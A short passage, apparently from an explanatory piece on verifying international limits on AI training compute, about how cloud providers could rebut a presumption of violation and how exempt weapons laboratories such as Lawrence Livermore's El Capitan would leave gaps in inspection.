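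The cloud company could not rebut the presumption on its own, because the evidence belongs to its customers. It would have to ask its few largest customers for proof and turn away any who refused. Applying the presumption to each large customer instead of the whole region would spare the smaller customers.

Some operators can't produce the evidence even if they are following the rules. El Capitan, the second-fastest machine in the November ranking, is at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that would not show its logs to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, but negotiators would more likely exempt such laboratories. An exempt machine the size of the imaginary supercomputer could train a model above the limit in 58 days, and outsiders would have no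 right to inspect it.
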